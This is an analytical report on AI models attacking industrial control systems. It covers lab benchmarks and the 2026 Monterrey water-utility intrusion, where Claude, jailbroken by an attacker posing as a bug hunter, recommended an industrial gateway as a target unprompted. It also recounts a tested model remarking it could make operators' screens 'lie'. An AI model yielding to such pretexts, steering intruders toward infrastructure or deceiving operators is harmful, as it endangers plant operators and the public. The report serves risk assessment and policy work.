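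The models met all eight of the firm's objectives. One model took just over 16 minutes to get past the perimeter and start taking actions in the control zone. In another test, a model found the robotic arm, took administrative control and moved it within minutes. During the SCADA test, a model changed a copy of the operators' screen that the control room wasn't using, noticed that nothing had happened, and corrected the mistake. It also found that one gateway had open connections to 14 industrial devices, including every PLC it had identified.

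Little of this needed new hacking techniques. Help Net Security reports that the models mostly used default passwords and the devices' own protocols, as a skilled engineer could have done, but worked faster. They did in a single run what had taken several specialists days. The intruders at the Polish wind and solar farms also used factory passwords, so the weaknesses in the laboratory are plausible.

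The findings are preliminary. Booz Allen used two unnamed models under supervision, and staff had to approve every exploit and every action with a physical effect, according to InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026). A supervisor can rescue a run by rejecting a bad idea, but an attacker who knows little about factories might approve it. Reaching "all eight objectives" also does not show how often the models succeed, because they may reach an objective on the first attempt or after many.

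Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running*, an opinion article, also points out that Booz Allen chose both the objectives and the environment, and that others would need to repeat the work. On its page *OT Cybersecurity for Business*, Booz Allen offers security services for the kind of plant its laboratory imitates. That gives the company more reason to announce eight successes out of eight than three, though it doesn't make the result false.

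### Getting a controller to obey

Inside the control network, an attacker has to use the equipment's communication protocols. The remaining 21 tasks in CritBench test this by connecting a model to software that imitates substation devices. The model might have to open a simulated breaker or alter a protection setting, and the benchmark checks a record hidden from the model to see whether the device changed.

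Keppler and colleagues ran the tasks under two conditions. In the baseline, the models relied almost entirely on a command line. In the other, they also had specialised functions for substation protocols, which let them read or write a value without formatting the message themselves.

| Model | Live tasks, basic tools | Live tasks, specialised tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 60.1% | 98.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 48.3% | 76.6% |
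| GPT-5 nano | 39.9% | 57.2% |
| MiniMax M2.5 (open-weight) | 31.2% | 82.6% |
| Qwen3.5 (open-weight) | 25.5% | 82.4% |

With the tools, the average score across the five models roughly doubles, from 41% to 79%. The two open-weight models gain the most, and both do much better with the tools than GPT-5.1 does without them. Testing a model alone can therefore badly understate what an attacker with such tools could do with it, and the tools only have to be written once. For the same reason, the 5.2% and 36.2% in the Frenos study are less reassuring than they look, though the two studies measured different things and may have used different open-weight models.

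The text of *CritBench* describes worse performance than its table shows. Keppler and colleagues write that the agents consistently failed to find the settings they were allowed to change, which is hard to reconcile with the table's 98.1% for GPT-5.1. They also report a pooled improvement from 58.1% to 77.8%, but averaging the table doesn't reproduce it. Perhaps the text describes the weaker models, or the pooled figure counts a different set of runs. It is fairly clear that performance improved, but the exact amount is less certain.

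Software that imitates a device leaves out the quirks of the manufacturer's equipment. PLCBench, which Zhou and colleagues released in August 2026, includes those quirks by using four commercial controllers from Siemens, Schneider, Beckhoff and Mitsubishi. It links each controller to a computer simulation of a physical process, which supplies sensor readings and responds to the controller's outputs.

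An agent in PLCBench starts with the controller's network address, a description of the process, a harmful goal and a limited view of what the process is doing. It isn't told which protocol the controller uses, how its program works or what each stored value does. It has an hour and 100 actions. The researchers ran five models on every combination of four controllers and four processes, three times each, for 240 runs.

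Only 75 runs, or 31%, reached the goal and held it. The table follows the losses along the way.

| Stage | Runs that reached it | Lost since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 240 | |
| Found the controller's service | 191 | 49 |
| Read valid data from it | 142 | 49 |
| Had a change accepted | 141 | 1 |
| Changed a value that the process uses | 137 | 4 |
| Held an abnormal state for 5 seconds | 115 | 22 |
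| Held the full goal for 30 seconds | 75 | 40 |

The largest early obstacle was communicating with the controllers. On the Siemens and Schneider controllers, 118 of 120 runs got as far as reading data. On the Beckhoff and Mitsubishi controllers, only 24 of 120 did, all by GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.5 Flash. A few of the successful runs needed dozens of actions to get a sensible reply.

Zhou and colleagues argue that an unusual protocol makes an attack harder but doesn't act as a security boundary. In a second experiment, they replaced the four physical controllers with a software controller that used a single common protocol, and the models changed a value that mattered to the process in all 60 runs. On the two difficult physical controllers, the models had lacked a way to start communicating, which a helpful tool or a better model would supply. The researchers caution that each protocol appeared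 on only one controller, so the results don't show that every Beckhoff or Mitsubishi installation would be as difficult.

Of the 142 runs that could read data, 137 went on to alter a value the process used. The researchers had deliberately left these controllers open to changes, so the result is not an estimate of how many real plants would be as easy to manipulate. But it is consistent with the 2026 attacks on exposed controllers at American water utilities.

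### Keeping a process in a harmful state

The late-stage failures in PLCBench bear on the argument that industrial attacks are limited mainly by a lack of process knowledge. Sixty-two runs changed a relevant value but still failed. In some of these, the process never left its normal range. In more of them, it left briefly, but the control logic brought it back or the agent couldn't keep it outside that range.

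The four simulated processes differ in difficulty. The simplest is a single tank that the agent must overfill slightly, and 25 of the 34 runs that changed a relevant value succeeded. The hardest is a set of four connected tanks. The agent must keep one very full and another about half full, but pumping water into one affects the others. Only 11 of the 33 runs that changed a relevant value succeeded. Success rates for the other two processes, a heater and a heated tank, fell in between.

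GPT-5.5 succeeded in 38 of its 48 runs, about half of the 75 successes across all five models. Gemini 3.5 Flash had 15 successes, Kimi K2.7 had nine, Sonnet 5 had eight and DeepSeek V4 Pro had five. The overall success rate of 31% averages one strong model and four much weaker ones, and only Gemini's rate is close to it. Anyone deciding which models belong in a severity tier should look at the strongest model's results.

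Eight of GPT-5.5's ten failed runs ended before it had changed a relevant value. For this model, communicating with the controller was therefore a bigger obstacle than understanding the process, the opposite of what the process-knowledge argument implies. The argument fits the other four models better, since together they succeeded in 37 of the 97 runs in which they changed a relevant value.

This test doesn't show how well an agent would do against a real plant. The agent could make a small change, watch what happened and try again, with no operator there to notice that a tank's level kept rising. It also knew from the start what the process was and which condition would be harmful, whereas an intruder at a refinery would have to work out both.

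Agents succeeded more often when they had more information about the physical process. Zhou and colleagues repeated 90 of the runs, using the two easier controllers and leaving out the single tank, and gave the agent extra data such as intermediate physical measurements and the state of the control loop. Successes rose from 38 to 57. Among runs that had changed a relevant value, the success rate rose from 44% to 64%. The agents were no better at reaching the controller, so the extra information appears to have helped with the physical part of the task.

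The project files that intruders took from American controllers in spring 2026 hold far more detail than these extra measurements. An agent with such files would presumably do better still, though nobody has published a test of this. The researchers conclude that plant owners should not automatically give users who can see detailed readings permission to change settings.

On the software controller, a larger proportion of runs reached a relevant change, but only 50% of those then succeeded, slightly below the 55% on the physical controllers. This is probably because only the two best models got through on the difficult physical controllers. With the communication problem gone, weaker models also reached the physical stage and failed there.

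PLCBench scores can also be low because the model refused tasks, which the researchers counted as valid failures. A developer might reasonably do the same when measuring the risk of a released product, but a hazard definition based on capability depends on what the model could do if someone removed its tendency to refuse.

### Defenders, safety systems and real machinery

| Test | Reaching the control network | Commanding equipment | Lasting physical effect |
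|---|---|---|---|
| Dragos contest | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| CritBench | Access given | Imitation devices | Not tested |
| Cooling Tower | From an initial foothold | Within the range | Not the measure of success |
| PLCBench | Address given | Real controllers | 30 seconds, simulated process |
| Booz Allen | From the perimeter | Real equipment | Short, supervised movements |
| Frenos | Planned | Planned or simulated | Not shown |

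None of the tests in the table involved staff trying to stop the model. Zhou and colleagues say they did not evaluate how operators would respond, and AISI's range had no defenders. Booz Allen's laboratory came closest to a defended site. InfoCom reports that firewalls, separate networks and protection software delayed or blocked some actions. One controller at first rejected a stop command, and a local setting prevented a motor from being started remotely. The models often found a way around these obstacles. However, the obstacles were all equipment, whereas a person who notices an intruder can disconnect the network or drive to the pump.

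Sixteen minutes may be enough time to pull a cable if someone on duty in the control room understands the alarms. An attacker could have all night at a village waterworks, where the operator may be asleep.

Nobody has published a test of a model against a separate, working safety instrumented system. PLCBench includes protective logic, but that logic runs on the same controller as everything else, and the researchers set most of the goals short of the point where it acts. For example, the simulated heater cuts out above 135°C, and the agent's task was to keep the temperature above 130°C. Success at such a goal shows that an agent can cause trouble before protection set only at the extremes acts, but not that it can defeat the protection.

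Booz Allen's models came across one safety device, a relay that trips breakers when it senses an electrical fault. Help Net Security reports that a model flagged the relay as critical to safety and came up with a plan for how it might interfere with the device. Such a plan can fail even when attackers have access. The attackers behind Triton reached a plant's safety controllers but failed to get their malware to work.

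Similar caution applies to one model's remark, reported in the Booz Allen coverage, that it could send commands to the controllers while making the operators' screens "lie". According to Eurasia Review, the model inferred that it could do this, and no real operator was deceived by false measurements.

PLCBench simulates its machinery, modeling each process with a few equations that a computer updates ten times a second. The simulation doesn't include physical failures such as a tank splitting at a weak seam or a heater catching fire. Zhou and colleagues sensibly chose simulation to avoid damaging equipment, and they say their study does not evaluate equipment damage or effects across a plant.

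Real plants have more values, interlocks and people than simulated ones, which should lower an agent's success rate. But PLCBench counts only deliberate, controlled manipulation, not accidental damage, and careless intruders have done real harm to water utilities. AI could therefore do more harm to a plant than the 31% figure suggests.

### Success once and success every time

Some attackers care much more about reliability than others. In PLCBench, GPT-5.5 succeeded at least once on each of the 16 combinations of controller and process, but it succeeded in all three attempts on only nine. No other model in the benchmark came near that consistency, and across all five models, only 12 of the 80 combinations of model, controller and process worked every time. Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts.

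A government preparing to sabotage one particular refinery might get only one chance, because a failed attempt can shut the plant down and bring in investigators, so a 30% success rate would be poor. The same rate would be ample for a group attacking a hundred exposed pumping stations, since it can move on to another station after a failure. The test runs resemble the second case more closely, because the researchers restored the controller and the process to their starting state before each new attempt.

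The tests also provide little information about cost, except for CritBench, where a typical GPT-5.1 run took 25 seconds and cost three cents. CritBench's tasks are much smaller than an attack on a plant, but at that price a group could afford many failed attempts.

### The newest models

None of the tests that name their models includes GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or 5.5, Claude Fable 5 or 5.1, Gemini 4 or Grok 4.7. *CritBench* stops at GPT-5.1 and PLCBench at GPT-5.5. Zhou and colleagues disclose that they used a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to help draft their paper, which suggests how quickly benchmarks become outdated. The two October studies may cover more recent systems, but Booz Allen and Frenos withheld the names, so a regulator can't tell which models earned the scores.

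Developers may well have tested these models themselves, even though OpenAI's overview of Astra reports no such test. Some work is certainly done in private, since Dragos' webinar announcement *frontier ai in ot defense* refers to "non-public work with frontier AI labs". A missing score is therefore weak evidence about a model, though it is somewhat stronger evidence about what its developer thought worth publishing.

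Models more capable than GPT-5.5 at general hacking would probably do at least as well on PLCBench, but how much better is a guess. GPT-5.5 already succeeded in 79% of its runs, so the benchmark has limited room to distinguish stronger models, and a higher score on the same four tanks and heaters would be weak evidence of skill against a refinery.

The evidence is still far better than it was at the end of 2025, when the main published result was a contest entry described by its makers. Researchers can now identify where an agent fails, and others can check some of the work. Keppler and colleagues have released their code. Zhou and colleagues plan to release theirs, along with a version that needs no physical controllers, but will withhold the successful attack sequences. AISI says it is building harder ranges with active defences. A regulator would learn much more from a model completing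 one of those than from three completions of Cooling Tower, which is undefended.

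## AI in real attacks on infrastructure operators

In the laboratory tests, researchers chose an industrial target and measured how far a model got, but real attackers may start out wanting something else. There is little public evidence of what they ask models to do. The two best-known cases date from 2026. An intruder at a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, used Anthropic's Claude and ended up trying to get into the utility's industrial systems. In August, US agencies warned that unnamed attackers were using AI to write tools for attacking Siemens controllers. Nobody has reported damage to equipment in either case.

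### How Claude found the gateway in Monterrey

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unidentified attacker broke into several Mexican government bodies and stole personal data, including 195 million tax records. Gambit Security, an Israeli company, uncovered the campaign and recovered files from servers the attacker controlled. It published a first account on 24 February and a technical report on 10 April, according to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*.

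The files included the attacker's exchanges with the models. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest* (2026) reports that the attacker sent 1,088 prompts and the AI ran 5,317 commands in response. That is about five commands per prompt, so the attacker delegated a lot of work but kept giving directions.

Accounts of the campaign's size differ. Gambit counted nine government agencies, while Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* gives 11 government organisations plus the water utility. Mexico's tax authority and electoral institute dismissed the reported breach, according to SC Media.

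Gambit asked Dragos to examine the attack on the utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 files, mostly malicious scripts written by AI. Claude planned the intrusion, wrote the tools and revised them when something failed. OpenAI's GPT models processed the collected data and wrote it up in Spanish. One of Claude's scripts ran to 17,000 lines, but it relied on publicly known techniques. Dragos was more struck by Claude's speed, as it did in hours what would normally take days or weeks.

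In January, an attacker got into a water utility's office network and had Claude survey it, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion*. Claude found a server with an industrial gateway, which passes data between the plant and the office, and a platform for monitoring and controlling equipment. Although the attacker had not asked it to look for operational technology (OT), Claude rated the server as valuable because of its link to critical infrastructure and recommended it as a priority target.

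Only a password protected the platform. Claude directed two rounds of automated password guessing, which failed, and the attacker went back to stealing data elsewhere. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached any control system or could see how the plant was running.

Help Net Security describes Monterrey as the place where the gap in attackers' industrial knowledge starts to close. That is true of recognising targets, since Claude identified an industrial gateway and understood why it mattered, which the attacker apparently could not have done alone. Knowing how to damage equipment, such as which valve position will wreck a compressor, is a different skill. The attempt ended at the log-in page, so it did not test that skill or show how Claude would have handled the waterworks' controls.

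Dragos says it has not seen AI autonomously compromise infrastructure in a real attack, and that current models add no new abilities specific to industrial systems. Its main concern is that many more intruders understand office networks than industrial plants, so a model that identifies industrial equipment for them could lead some to target it. Dragos sells the kind of industrial network monitoring it recommends, but the concern is still reasonable.

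Data thieves may have little reason to take control of a pump. The Monterrey attacker gave up after two rounds of guessing, which suggests only a passing interest. Extortion could provide a stronger motive. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters extortion group who used Claude in their break-ins. At one energy company, they claimed they could remotely control the charging current of electric-car chargers in customers' homes. Anthropic reports this only as the criminals' claim, and they had reason to exaggerate.

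### What Anthropic and OpenAI said

Anthropic said it had investigated, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026). An Anthropic representative said the hacker kept probing Claude until its guardrails failed, although Claude still refused some requests during the campaign. SC Media reports that the attacker posed as a bug hunter and got around Claude's objection to deleting logs by claiming to be doing authorised security research.

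OpenAI's role is less clear. Gambit said the attacker turned to ChatGPT when Claude ran into trouble, asking among other things how to move through a network and how likely detection was. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had resisted, according to Heise's *Claude*. After Dragos published its findings in May, OpenAI gave Infosecurity Magazine a fuller statement, reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos*. OpenAI said the attacker had carried out the campaign with other companies' models and had used GPT-4.1 at the same time to analyse and summarise stolen content. It called this kind of analysis "inherently dual use" and said it had banned the accounts.

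Both statements can be true if the chatbot refused to give hacking advice while GPT-4.1, which the attacker accessed through OpenAI's API, summarised files. Sorting many documents is ordinary office work, and a model may have no way to detect that they were stolen.

### The warning about Siemens controllers

On 19 August 2026, the National Security Agency, CISA, the FBI, the Energy Department and the EPA jointly issued the warning *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*. They reported that attackers were searching for Siemens controllers exposed to the internet and using AI-generated scripts disguised as legitimate monitoring tools. The scripts could read and change a controller's memory and its program. The targets were mostly in manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and commercial facilities, and the targeted models included some safety controllers.

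The agencies described attackers reading and writing data on the controllers but did not report whether any of the writes affected a physical process. They judged that the attackers were probably exploring these sites and testing their tools in preparation for later disruption.

They stated as fact that AI was used but did not explain how they knew. They may have had captured scripts, information from an AI company or secret intelligence. They also said AI was "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to write working attack scripts, but gave no measurements. The claim is plausible, since the scripts used public information, a freely available programming library and known weaknesses. But it is weaker evidence than the Monterrey files, which outside researchers have examined.

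The agencies listed disruption, damaged equipment and safety incidents as possible outcomes. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs* likewise describes reconnaissance and testing, not confirmed destructive attacks. Some coverage went further, such as TechRadar's *Des hackers utilisent des malwares générés par IA*, whose headline claims that hackers are using AI-generated malware to strike American infrastructure on an unprecedented scale.

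Siemens said the next day that it had not detected more attacks than usual or any previously unknown flaws in its products, according to Fox Business' *US warns of active cyber threat targeting critical infrastructure*. This is consistent with the agencies' warning, which described known flaws and poorly protected controllers. A manufacturer also may not see attacks on equipment its customers have connected to the internet.

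### Attacks with no known link to AI

Four weeks earlier, on 22 July, US agencies had updated a separate warning, the FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026). It originally covered Rockwell Automation controllers, and the update added Schneider Electric and Siemens equipment. Although both warnings mention Siemens, Tenable's *Frequently asked questions about the active threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* treats them as related but separate, and notes that the agencies named no group in the August one.

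The summer attacks on American water utilities came between the two warnings. Jones (2026), in *What we know so far about the hacking campaign*, reports that suspicion has fallen on groups linked to Iran. Sabin (2026), in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*, connected the attacks with AI. This is a reasonable warning about what AI makes easier, but nobody has publicly shown that the attackers who locked operators out of their pumps used a model, and changing a controller's password and address doesn't require one.

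| Case | Public evidence of AI use | Known effect on equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Monterrey, January 2026 | Recovered prompts, commands and scripts | None |
| Siemens controllers, August 2026 | US agencies' statement, basis not given | None reported |
| Israeli food producer, May 2026 | None known | Compressors destroyed |
| American water utilities, summer 2026 | None known | Operators locked out; some floods and lost pressure |

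Of these four attacks, some have public evidence of AI use and others did physical harm, but none is known to have involved both. This doesn't show that AI is useless for sabotage, because researchers learned of the AI use in Monterrey from the attacker's files, and no such files are public for the other attacks.

Since then, the news has been more about AI's capabilities than new attacks. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 21 October 2026) covered new research.

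### How investigators establish AI use

An investigator at a damaged plant can often recover the commands that reached the equipment, but a command to open a valve looks the same whether a person or a model wrote it. The style of any script they find is also a weak clue, because people copy and edit code that models write, and models learned to code from people.

The speed of an attack can also be misleading evidence of AI use. The August warning advised plants to watch for connection patterns that look like automated scripts rather than human operators. That advice is sensible for catching intruders, but hackers were automating their work long before language models existed.

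AI companies have better evidence, since they can see the requests made to their own models. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese-linked group had used Claude Code, its programming tool, for espionage. According to Check Point Research, Anthropic detected this only through its own monitoring and published no technical traces that others could check, and independent researchers disputed the account. In the Monterrey case, by contrast, Gambit found the attacker's own record of the work.

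A company can also attribute activity in its logs to the wrong person. One hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, the credentials that let a customer's software use a model. Anthropic says activity on a stolen key appears to come from the key's owner. Attackers may not know which model they are using. One fraudulent reseller sold cheap access to Claude but secretly passed its customers' requests to another company's model. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on a private machine leaves no record with any provider.

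The known cases therefore over-represent attackers who used commercial models and were careless enough to get caught, or whose provider chose to publish the case. Anthropic says the cases in its September report are among the most notable it found and aren't typical, so they can't be used to estimate how often criminals use AI.

Even a complete record can't show how much Claude helped, because nobody knows how this attacker would have managed alone. Dragos estimated that Claude saved days or weeks, but that estimate compares the intrusion with an ordinary manual one. Gambit found that the attacker broke into several victims by hand, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026), so they had some ability without Claude. Claude's help is easier to identify at the utility, where the record shows that it raised the idea of attacking the industrial platform.

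Investigators used to treat a sophisticated attack as a sign of a well-funded group, often a government. Anthropic argues that this inference is now unreliable because AI lets individuals run campaigns that once needed a skilled team. The same doubt applies to the refrigeration plant, where the attackers clearly understood the compressors but could have learned about them from a manual, a former engineer or an AI model.

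### A target that appears halfway through

The Monterrey attacker was collecting government records and showed no interest in water until Claude found the gateway. A target-based rule would have applied at different points depending on how it defined critical infrastructure. If the definition covered operators, the rule would have applied once the attacker entered the utility's office network. If it covered assets, the rule might not have applied until Claude singled out the gateway. If it used the American list of sectors, which includes government facilities, the rule could have applied from the first theft of records, long before any industrial system was at risk.

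A rule based on completed harm would probably have missed the industrial side of the Monterrey attack. A machine-written entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Targets Mexican Water Utility* (2026), classes the attack as an incident because of the stolen data. The entry does not represent the OECD's official view, but its classification follows from what the attacker achieved.

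SB 53 would also be hard to apply to this case, because it counts a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human supervision. The attacker supervised the intrusion in general and sent more than a thousand prompts, but Claude proposed the industrial target. If the password guessing had worked and led to a disaster, the developer could have cited the prompts as proof of supervision, and a prosecutor could have answered that nobody told Claude to target the water system.

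The industrial target emerged too late to help the company running the model judge how dangerous the model was, but early enough to be useful during the attack. A filter that read only the attacker's requests would not have found an industrial target, but one that also read Claude's answers could have stopped the session when Claude recommended the platform.

Developers could test for this behaviour before release by asking a model to survey an ordinary office network that contains an industrial gateway, without mentioning the plant, and checking whether it proposes the gateway as a target. The published laboratory tests don't measure this, because people chose the industrial targets in advance. A high score would be hard to interpret. A security consultant surveying the same network for its owner should also point out the gateway, so what matters is whether the model then helps an intruder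 attack it.

The Siemens activity presents the opposite difficulty, because asking a model for a program that reads a Siemens controller reveals an industrial target in the first request. But plant engineers have good reasons to ask for the same thing, and the attackers disguised their scripts as the monitoring tools that engineers use. A developer who treated every such request as an attack on infrastructure would probably refuse far more engineers than intruders.

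## Whether infrastructure attacks should have their own tier

Many of the people who have published warnings about AI and industrial plants sell security to those plants. They argue that attacks on operational technology (OT) are a separate kind of danger, but that alone doesn't justify a separate tier in an AI hazard definition. The case for a tier also requires that the attacks can kill people or set off other failures, that they take skills ordinary cyber tests don't measure, that an AI model can supply those skills, and that naming the tier would change what developers test and guard against.

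### Deaths and knock-on failures

*AI and the Hydra Effect* (2025), an article in Small Wars Journal, argues that terrorists and criminals can exploit outdated industrial equipment faster than its owners can respond, which could lead to cascading failures. *The Physical Consequences of OT Hacks*, a trade article, argues that a breach of an office network costs money, but a breach in a plant has physical consequences. It gives the example of a temperature sensor reading that is wrong by one degree, which could contaminate a batch of medicine.

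Colonial Pipeline, one of that article's examples, counts against the distinction. The company shut the pipeline down because it couldn't be sure what else the intruders had compromised, so a breach of office systems had physical consequences. The best evidence of deaths from cyberattacks also comes from ransomware in hospitals. No attack on industrial systems, from Stuxnet to the 2026 water intrusions, is publicly known to have killed anyone.

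A supporter of the tier can answer that a short record is weak evidence about rare disasters, and that the Triton attack on a plant's safety controllers could have ended much worse. The strength of this answer depends on how much a model raises the chance of such a disaster. In a rough calculation, raising the yearly chance of a chemical release that kills 500 people by two percentage points adds an average of ten deaths a year. Doubling the rate of hospital ransomware would add about seven to 11 on the Medicare estimate. If the model raises the chance of the release by only 0.02 points, the average falls to one death in ten years. Nobody yet knows which increase is more realistic.

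The claim is sound for worst cases, but it isn't specific to operational technology (OT). The chemical release is terrible because 500 people die, and NIST's example of a spreading blackout starts with the failure of a communications network, which an attacker might cause without touching an industrial controller. Deaths and cascading failures are reasons to have a tier for deaths and lost services, whatever kind of computer the attacker used.

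### What ordinary cyber tests leave out

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues wrote in 2025 that most evaluations of AI hacking had focused on generic IT or on knowledge questions, and that industrial work takes significantly different skills. The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 account of current practice supports this. It lists six skills that testers commonly measure: reconnaissance, social engineering, writing malicious code, finding and exploiting flaws, using hacking tools, and moving through networks. None of the descriptions mentions a controller or a physical process.

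*AI Just Changed Vulnerability Discovery Forever*, from the industrial security company Nozomi Networks, also argues that industrial protocols, hardware and threat models all differ from those in IT, and that defenders are worse off if their tools aren't calibrated for their environment. Nozomi has a commercial interest in this argument, but the technical differences are real.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) is a recent example of the usual approach. It rates the Beam model's autonomous hacking as "competent but clearly bounded" based on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model breaks into a test system to retrieve a planted string. The report calls strong performance on these challenges "necessary but not sufficient" evidence of real-world uplift. It is right that strong performance is not sufficient, but it may not be necessary either, because a model that does badly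 at these challenges might still tell an intruder who is already inside a plant which pump to stop.

Max Heinemeyer, a security specialist interviewed by Techzine, worries less about state hackers abusing an obscure protocol than about utilities with "shoddy internet connections and default credentials", which attackers can now find with automatic scanners and AI tools. If he is right, the important skills are basic ones that a general cyber test already covers.

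Whether infrastructure attacks should have their own tier depends on which harm the tier is for. A tier for lasting damage would cover an ability that general tests miss, since the weaker models in PLCBench often failed to keep a process in a harmful state. But the 2026 water attacks wouldn't justify that tier, because locking operators out of their pumps took little skill.

### Could a model supply the missing engineer?

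In *Beyond the digital perimeter*, Vinayak Godse argues that AI could supply expertise that attackers of industrial systems have lacked. The scarce resource in these attacks, he writes, was usually the process engineer who understood what would happen after the break-in, rather than the exploit. That knowledge was split among specialists who rarely worked from the same documents. A model can read the engineering diagrams, the vendor manuals, the controller's program and the plant's past readings together. It can also work out what operators watch, which would help an attacker hide a slow change from them.

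Alspach (2026) reports in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* that experts believe powerful models are dramatically lowering the barriers to attacking specialised equipment. Lior Frenkel, who runs the industrial security firm Waterfall, says in *Mythos, Zero Days and OT Cybersecurity* that AI is "democratizing" attacks once confined to elite government teams.

Industrial firms already ask public AI models about their OT problems, and Help Net Security reports that Kaspersky expects attackers eventually to benefit from the knowledge that builds up there. This argument is weaker than Godse's because it requires the providers to train on those conversations or someone to steal them.

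*Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, an older paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, predicted that using machine learning to model an industrial process would mean fewer failed attacks by advanced groups but would not make less sophisticated attackers any better. In the Monterrey intrusion, Claude pointed out an industrial gateway to somebody who was looking for data to steal. This seems to contradict the prediction, but recognising a gateway is much easier than modelling a waterworks. AI may help newcomers find industrial equipment and help experts decide what to do with it. If so, companies that base their thresholds on unskilled attackers are looking at the wrong group for the most damaging attacks.

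This is still mostly prediction. Dragos saw no new industrial abilities in Monterrey. Fadilpašić (2026) describes the situation as "not disastrous just yet" in *AI is getting closer to being able to exploit OT*. The published industrial tests mostly measure what a model can do by itself or under supervision, which doesn't show how much it would help a particular attacker.

A controlled trial would test Godse's argument better than another round of benchmarks. In the trials the Frontier Model Forum describes, some people get a model's help and others get only existing tools, such as a search engine. A trial for OT could recruit people who know office networks but have never worked in a plant, and give both groups the same controller connected to a simulated process. None of the industrial tests published so far did this, and a developer has no particular reason to fund such a trial unless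 its policy requires the result.

### Whether naming the tier changes anything

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it said could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. *OT Security in the Age of AI Exploits*, an article on a specialist's website, calls the consequences for industrial systems "The Threat Anthropic Didn't Talk About". A supporter of a separate infrastructure tier would say the omission was predictable, because Anthropic's threshold mentioned zero-day exploits but not industrial plants.

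But Microsoft's cyber tier and the Frontier Model Forum's advice already name infrastructure, and this has had no clear effect on which skills developers commonly test.

Developers can also protect infrastructure without a tier for it. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI rates its specialist model GPT-6 Cyber as Critical. The reported results are for general hacking, with the model scoring 48.5% on the ExploitGym benchmark, against 42.4% for Astra, and helping find 81 new flaws in Firefox. Yet the model blocks attempts to attack critical infrastructure, including power stations and water treatment plants, and OpenAI gives access only to participants in a programme for defenders.

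That is a strong objection, but blocking a request about a water treatment plant doesn't show how much OpenAI's model could help someone who got past the filter, or who asked about a pump without saying what it was for. A tier with its own threshold would require the developer to test the model and decide whether it had crossed that threshold, whereas listing infrastructure attacks as an example in a longer sentence does not. This is an inference from how the policies work, and no company has tested it.

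A tier in a company's policy also does not apply to models outside that company. Paddy Harrington, the analyst quoted by TechTarget, says larger attack groups are already using open-source models to build their own systems for cyberattacks. This limits every rule aimed at developers, whether or not it mentions infrastructure.

### The case against a separate tier

The simplest objection to a separate tier is that the danger already follows from general hacking ability. Nozomi Networks' *How CISOs Should Rethink OT/IoT Cybersecurity Priorities* says that frontier AI "does not create a new OT/IoT security problem" and instead changes the cost and speed of exploitation. OpenAI similarly treats danger to industrial systems as a consequence of being able to exploit everything. GPT-5.5's results in PLCBench give this view some support, since most of its failures came before it had changed anything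 that mattered to the industrial process.

Splitting an attack into stages shows where general ability falls short. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes setting thresholds with Bayesian networks, which link uncertain events by their probabilities. In the simplest version, an attack succeeds only if every stage does, so its chance of success is the product of the chances for each stage. The invented figures below compare the browser expert, which is good at breaking in, with the plant engineer, which can't hack.

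| Help the attacker has | Reaches the control network | Controller accepts the change | Harmful state lasts | Whole attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 80% | 10% | 1.6% |
| Browser expert | 60% | 80% | 10% | 4.8% |
| Plant engineer | 20% | 80% | 50% | 8% |
| Both | 60% | 80% | 50% | 24% |

A general hacking test would rate the browser expert far above the plant engineer, although the plant engineer adds more danger here. If the controller is open to the internet, the attacker always reaches it, so the browser expert adds nothing, while the plant engineer raises the chance of success from 8% to 40%. The order reverses with other figures. For example, an attacker who only wants to stop the process may already find the last stage easy, and would then gain more from the browser expert.

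Measures of general cyber ability cover attacks in which gaining access is the hard part, but they may miss other attacks. This is a reason to also measure the skill of holding an industrial process in a harmful state, though it isn't yet a reason to create a separate tier based on targets.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *You Can't Patch a Running Plant* also disputes the claim that AI brings nothing new. It argues that AI helps software makers write patches faster, but plants can't install them at that pace, so IT gets a benefit that OT doesn't. This is a convincing reason to give plant owners more time or help before a powerful model is released. But it concerns the victims' ability to recover, which a developer can account for in its release plan without changing the model's rating.

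Another objection is that the labels are arbitrary. MITRE's *Principles for Reducing AI Cyber Risk in Critical Infrastructure* (2023) called the topics of critical infrastructure and AI "simply too vast to meaningfully address" without setting priorities. They have grown since, and the policy group ARI (2026) wants the US government to designate the AI sector itself as critical infrastructure. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* describes a July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model attacked a platform for sharing AI software. If a hazard definition followed ARI's proposed designation, that attack might rank with one on a waterworks.

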